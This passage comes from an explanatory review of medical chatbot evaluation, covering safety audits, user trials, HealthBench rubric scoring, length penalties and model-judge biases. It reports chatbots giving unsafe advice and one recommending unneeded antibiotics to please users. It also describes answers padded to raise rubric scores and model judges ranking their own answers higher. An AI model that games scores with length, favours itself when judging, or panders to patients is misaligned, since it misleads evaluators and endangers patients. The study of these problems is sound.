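| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

The average ratings are a poor guide to safety. GPT-4o scored 0.37 points higher than Llama but gave unsafe answers just as often. It scored almost the same as Gemini but gave unsafe answers nearly twice as often, though that difference could be due to chance.

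Some of the errors were obvious. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could give the baby a fatal infection. GPT-4o recommended water for a constipated baby, although infants under six months shouldn't have any.

Other objections set a very high standard. One reviewer criticised GPT-4o's answer about a child who had swallowed a penny because it didn't check that the object was a penny and not, say, a button battery. That is a good question for a doctor to ask, but many doctors writing a quick reply would probably take the parent's word. The most common fault was failing to ask for necessary information. The chatbots almost always answered at once, even when the right advice depended on something they hadn't been told, such as how far along a pregnant woman with bleeding was.

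Only one physician judged each question, so the study could not measure agreement between physicians. This matters because Dash and colleagues' physicians had agreed little about which answers were harmful. Draelos and colleagues calculated that a 5% unsafe rate would mean over two million unsafe answers a month in the United States, but this estimate assumes people usually ask questions as risky as those in the study.

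### Physicians' answers under the same scrutiny

The audit included no physicians' answers. Draelos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe written advice, but thought the rate was probably far below 5%, because a patient's own doctor has the medical record and remembers earlier visits. That may be true of clinic messages, but the reasoning doesn't apply to the volunteers on AskDocs, who had no medical record and no earlier visits to remember.

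Where researchers have examined physicians' answers closely, as in the Hannover study and the Med-PaLM 2 pilot, they have found some errors and potentially harmful advice. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In June and July 2025, nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and one made by telling GPT-4o what to change in its draft. Two other doctors rated all three answers for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm without knowing how each had been produced.

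Both kinds of AI-assisted answer scored significantly higher than the doctors' own on accuracy and completeness, and significantly lower on likelihood of harm. The difference was clearest for completeness. Raters considered 14 of the 144 answers that doctors wrote from scratch harmful (9.7%), compared with seven of the AI-assisted answers that doctors edited directly (4.9%) and five of those they revised by instructing the AI (3.5%).

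The doctors changed only 24% of the drafts when they could edit directly, and 35% when they gave instructions. The AI-assisted answers were therefore mostly GPT-4o's text, which a doctor had read and accepted. The study doesn't show how the drafts would have scored without that review, which caught errors, including a false assurance to patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye.

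The check also missed things. One doctor normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgment.

The doctors' own answers averaged only 90 characters, or about 15 words, compared with about 340 characters for the assisted ones. One answer that raters judged inaccurate and harmful told the patient that bed rest wasn't necessary and that normal activities could resume. This is reasonable for most activities, but the brief answer is harmful because it leaves out an exception for swimming. Another doctor in the study would forbid swimming for the first month, and a patient who swims regularly might well count it as a normal activity.

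The 9.7% for doctors writing from scratch falls within the 5% to 13.5% range that Draelos and colleagues found for chatbots. The two studies used different questions and definitions of harm, so this doesn't show that doctors and chatbots are equally dangerous. But the overlap makes it hard to treat the audit's figures as evidence that patients would be safer with a physician's typed reply. To test that, auditors would have to apply the same checklist to both kinds of answer without knowing the source of each.

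### A correct answer and a correct decision

In all of these studies, someone judged a finished text. In an Oxford-led randomised trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues instead tested what happens when people have to use a chatbot to reach a decision (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine being the patient, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at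 home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

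The transcripts show where the correct answer was lost.

| Stage | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left out relevant information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Small differences in wording also mattered. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters story, describes two people who gave the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

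The second drop was larger, and it came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked correct conditions only slightly more often than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The scoring also favors longer lists, since a list needs only one relevant condition to count as correct.

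A preference study can't detect this second loss. A physician who reads a list of three possible causes knows which one is urgent and may give the answer credit for including it, but a patient has to work out which one that is. This is a reason to be careful with completeness, which evaluators consistently reward, because a fuller answer can be better written and still leave the patient with a harder choice.

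The first loss is only partly visible, because evaluators could judge only how well each answer dealt with what the patient had written. The questions on AskDocs came from real patients, who had presumably left things out too. Doctors in a clinic ask for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

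### Newer models and newer trials

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are now old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and said that the company had phased out the model tested and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI, added that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health instead of a made-up case.

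A newer model may ask better questions and state more firmly which possibility matters, which could reduce both losses. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much, because the old models already had nearly all the knowledge needed to name a condition in the scenarios. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggested the same problems remained.

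Some of that newer evidence is disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, and found that it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the evaluation forced the model to pick one of four options and prevented it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. OpenAI made a similar point in a report by Advisory Board (2026). If the objection is right, testing a model without a real user can also make it look worse, the reverse of the Oxford problem.

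In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), one of two studies from October 2026 that involved real users, researchers offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Two were designed for the task and the third had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialised chatbots as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, but about equally safe. Users of those chatbots also more often felt prepared, confident and satisfied. Satisfaction therefore rose with comprehensiveness but would have been no guide to safety. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before they could know whether it had helped them at the appointment.

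The other study followed 98 patients at a clinic in Boston, who described their symptoms to a Google chatbot up to five days before seeing a doctor. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The patients and their symptoms were real, which answers Goh's objection. But the study had no comparison group, and a doctor saw every patient afterwards. Unlike the Oxford trial, neither study tested whether people who rely on a chatbot alone make better decisions than people without one.

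### When people prefer the wrong treatment

Readers can also understand a correct answer and reject it because it differs from the treatment they are used to. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore, where many patients are used to receiving antibiotics for colds and injections for headaches.

The researchers and two local physicians wrote conversations about a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhea and a tension headache. Each conversation had two versions with the same diagnosis and nearly the same dialogue. One ended with the treatment that guidelines recommend, such as rest, fluids and paracetamol for the cold. The other ended with what local doctors often prescribe instead: an antibiotic for the cold, a drug to stop the toddler's diarrhea, a paracetamol injection for the headache. One hundred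 adults on a large office campus read both versions and chose whose advice they would accept.

Fifty-four of the 100 participants chose the wrong treatment for at least two of the three conditions. That is too close to half to show a real preference for the wrong treatments, but participants did not favor the correct advice either. The share was 72% among people who had not gone beyond grade 12 and 36% among those with a degree.

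In explaining their choices, some participants said that advice to rest was no treatment at all, since they could rest without seeing a doctor. Only two people objected that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Others described the chatbot that overprescribed as smarter, more understanding or "more empathetic", although the two chatbots had behaved alike until the final recommendation. Recommending what people wanted seems to have made that chatbot appear warmer, whereas the concern in studies of tone is that warmth makes medical content seem better.

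The researchers then added a sentence or two to the correct advice, explaining for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. Of 100 new participants, 85 preferred this version. So people can prefer a correct answer, and an explanation may increase its appeal more than sympathy would. The result probably overstates the effect, because participants saw both conversations side by side, and the explanation in one warned them directly against the treatment in the other. A patient who has just come home with a prescription for antibiotics might be harder to persuade.

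The study compared only chatbots, and people had written the conversations. But it is also relevant to comparisons with physicians, because the wrong treatments came from medical practice. Raghunath and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which up to 45% of prescriptions at 13 Indian hospitals departed from standard recommendations, and a survey in which up to 88% of doctors said they had prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. If researchers compared a chatbot that follows the guidelines with these doctors, evaluators could prefer the doctors' answers even if the chatbot gave better advice.

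## Scoring by written criteria and by model judges

In rubric scoring, physicians write criteria for a good answer to each question and assign points to each criterion. A grader, either a person or a language model (a "model judge"), then checks which criteria an answer meets. Because physicians set the criteria beforehand, graders have less room to reward advice that merely sounds familiar or kind.

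Suppose a man writes that his back has hurt since he moved a sofa on Saturday, that his groin and inner thighs went numb this morning, and that he would like some stretches. The numbness could mean that a slipped disc is squeezing the nerves at the base of his spine. Without urgent surgery, he could permanently lose control of his bladder. One answer, 2,000 characters long, sympathises with him, explains that back strain is common, describes four stretches and suggests paracetamol. The other is much shorter:

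> Numbness there can mean trapped nerves at the bottom of the spine. Please go to an emergency department today, even if the pain is bearable.

| Criterion | Points available | Long answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to an emergency department today | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Links the numbness to compressed nerves | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asks whether he can urinate normally | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a safe painkiller | 3 | 3 | 0 |
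| Acknowledges his discomfort | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends exercise despite the numbness | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | 17 |

The positive criteria are worth 27 points, so the brief answer scores 17 ÷ 27, or 63%, and the long one scores −11%. A grader who had never heard of this emergency would still reach that result, because a physician included it in the criteria. The same grader might well have chosen the longer, kinder answer if asked only which was better.

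OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, works this way. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and that the overall score is an average across conversations. The rubrics are usually longer than the one above. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade Google's AI summaries of health searches and reports a median of 12 criteria per answer. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

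### Physicians with unlimited time

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around clinicians' own uses of a chatbot: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. For a baseline, OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their specialty with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

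| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

These physicians had no deadline, worked in their own field and could look things up, so haste is a much weaker explanation for the model's lead here than on AskDocs, where the volunteers may have rushed. GPT-5.4 led the physicians by only 4.4 points by itself, but by 15.3 points inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for health professionals that can search millions of peer-reviewed sources.

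The physicians who wrote for the Med-PaLM 2 and diabetes studies had no time limit but still gave short answers, so they may not have spent much time on them. A specialist who tells a colleague only the fact that matters may lose points for leaving out background the colleague already knows.

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI built the test and scored its own models on it, but not all of OpenAI's choices favoured those models. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' faults, and OpenAI over-represented the conversations that were hardest for its models by a factor of 3.5. This probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', because a conversation that is hard for a model isn't necessarily hard for a specialist.

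*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, whose reviews of sample answers become criteria for measuring its models. OpenAI's developers therefore had long experience with which answers score well on such criteria, while a physician answering a task for the first time probably had none.

The physicians' answers could score 43.7 without being bad, because few answers of a sensible length could meet every criterion. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 checked 1,281 "ideal" answers supplied with the original HealthBench, and 77% of them met fewer than three quarters of the criteria for good content.

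In June 2026, OpenAI also reported that a panel of physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above answers by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. Because physicians did the rating, a model judge's biases can't explain this result, but the length and tone of the answers might.

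### A penalty for long answers

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), long answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria, and developers could use them to raise a score without making a model safer or more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them at the same rate. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment reduced its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

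Adjusting for answer length can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 before adjustment. GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer on average, and after adjustment GPT-6 Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

The table shows length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional from September 2026, taken from the system card and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 63.4, which OpenAI later corrected to 64.7 after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

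| Model | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

If the physicians' score of 43.7 is still comparable, the best model's lead over them had reached 21 points. The order of the rival models is less certain. For example, when Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI scored an answer from Opus 5 instead, which may be why Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Fable 5.

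*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a different medical model, provides an outside check. It reports scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. These are close to the scores OpenAI reported, but OpenAI's model leads by 1.3 points instead of 4.1. The different settings could explain the smaller lead.

A length penalty can't correct a rubric that gives too much weight to minor points. Suppose the physicians had added eight criteria to the back pain rubric, worth three points each, for advice on things like heat packs, sleeping positions and lifting. If the long answer met all eight, it would have 21 of 51 points, or 41%. The brief answer would still have 17 points, but its score would fall to 33%. Because it is only 140 characters long, OpenAI's length adjustment would raise its score by about 5.5 percentage points. It would still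 score lower than the long answer, even though only the brief answer includes the advice to go to hospital.

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, found that models tend to meet minor criteria more often than critical ones. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and weighted 184 criteria from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but 32% to 42% of the critical ones. In one case, all three kept the heart-failure diagnosis from a patient's admission and missed a falling blood marker that was evidence against it.

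The low scores are partly by design, because the researchers kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. The cases also had only ten trivial criteria between them. A single obstetric case accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Ismail and colleagues argue that people comparing whole answers would probably have found all of them fluent and plausible. That seems likely, but the researchers didn't collect preferences.

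### How model judges grade

Physicians would need a very long time to check thousands of answers against a dozen criteria each, so model judges do most of the grading. GPT-4.1 grades answers on the original HealthBench, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models' answers on HealthBench Professional.

Model judges do fairly well when the criteria are specific. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares graders' verdicts with physicians' on 34 widely shared HealthBench criteria. On its measure, guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, the average physician 0.65 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.62. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with one another, although the physicians often disagreed.

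In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three model judges agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of verdicts. A constant verdict of "not met" would have matched the clinicians on about 62%. But when at least two judges disagreed with a clinician, the researchers asked the clinician to reconsider, which may have raised the final agreement.

Broad criteria leave a judge more room for interpretation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked while caring for patients. The same models then scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers to each question. The answers weren't labeled with the names of the models that had written them.

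Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. If the 0.59 is on the same five-point scale as the paper's other averages, it is nearly half the gap of about 1.3 points between the strongest and weakest models. The researchers compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge and controlled for which model wrote each one.

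Longer answers may deserve some of their higher scores, since completeness was one of the criteria. But Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Replacing human readers with a model judge doesn't stop length from inflating scores.

All eight judges also favoured their own answers, ranking them higher than the other seven judges did on average. The mean difference was 1.22 places, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them about 4.7.

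Because this method compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. A model that ranks its own answer higher than other judges do could still be right, and the physician review that might settle this is incomplete. On a sample of 100 questions, the average bias was about the same without the rubric (1.26 places). Telling judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which hiding the author's name doesn't remove.

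HealthBench Professional's criteria are much more specific than "clinical utility", so a judge has less opportunity to favour its own style. But Pombal and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no criteria. An OpenAI judge could therefore give OpenAI's models a small advantage. Physicians may be at a larger disadvantage, since Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also found that model judges may prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, partly because of the AI answers' length and wording.

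Researchers could check for this bias with the dataset in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), which contains 9,217 physicians' scores for answers by 160 clinicians and nine models. If a model judge scored the clinicians' answers lower than physicians did, but not the models' answers, it would be biased against human writing.

### When the judge must find the omission

Scoring is harder for a model judge that isn't told what an answer should contain. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise medical answers that left out important information. They used three judges (Llama 3.3, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) with several kinds of instructions.

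Each judge's result is given as an area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge would have an AUC of 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

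The judges did best on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 had produced the reference verdicts by applying physicians' criteria. On the other dataset, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, no judge scored above 0.56. None of the three judges was a leading model when the study came out in April 2026, so a current model might do better.

Agreement on a verdict could also be misleading. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different reasons in 30.2%. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who revised the answer to satisfy the judge would have made it longer without adding the clinician's warning.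 GPT-5 Mini matched the reasons, so the percentages also depend on a model's judgment.

When DeLucia and colleagues gave the judges HealthBench's physician-written criteria, their AUC rose to 0.85–0.93. The study excluded these results as circular because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference verdicts. Still, checking whether an answer mentions numbness is much easier than realising that it should.

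### What the criteria leave out

Most of the medical judgment in a rubric score comes from the physicians who wrote the criteria. An answer loses no points for omitting a warning sign they forgot to include, and it may lose none for a false statement they didn't anticipate, such as an invented drug interaction. A human evaluator who reads the whole answer might notice either problem.

Ismail and colleagues had a second clinician review each rubric for missing criteria and badly chosen weights. This should catch one clinician's mistakes, and more specialised reviewers might catch more, but it won't reveal a mistaken belief that both clinicians share. The criteria also relied mainly on British and American guidance, which may not suit a hospital with different drugs and equipment. But where doctors routinely prescribe antibiotics for colds, as in the Bangalore study, local physicians could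 write a criterion that rewards the wrong treatment.

A rubric can also reflect a mistake shared by the whole profession. One written in 1980 for a patient with a stomach ulcer would probably have rewarded advice about stress and antacids. Doctors didn't yet know that bacteria cause many ulcers, so recommending antibiotics would have earned no points and might have lost some.
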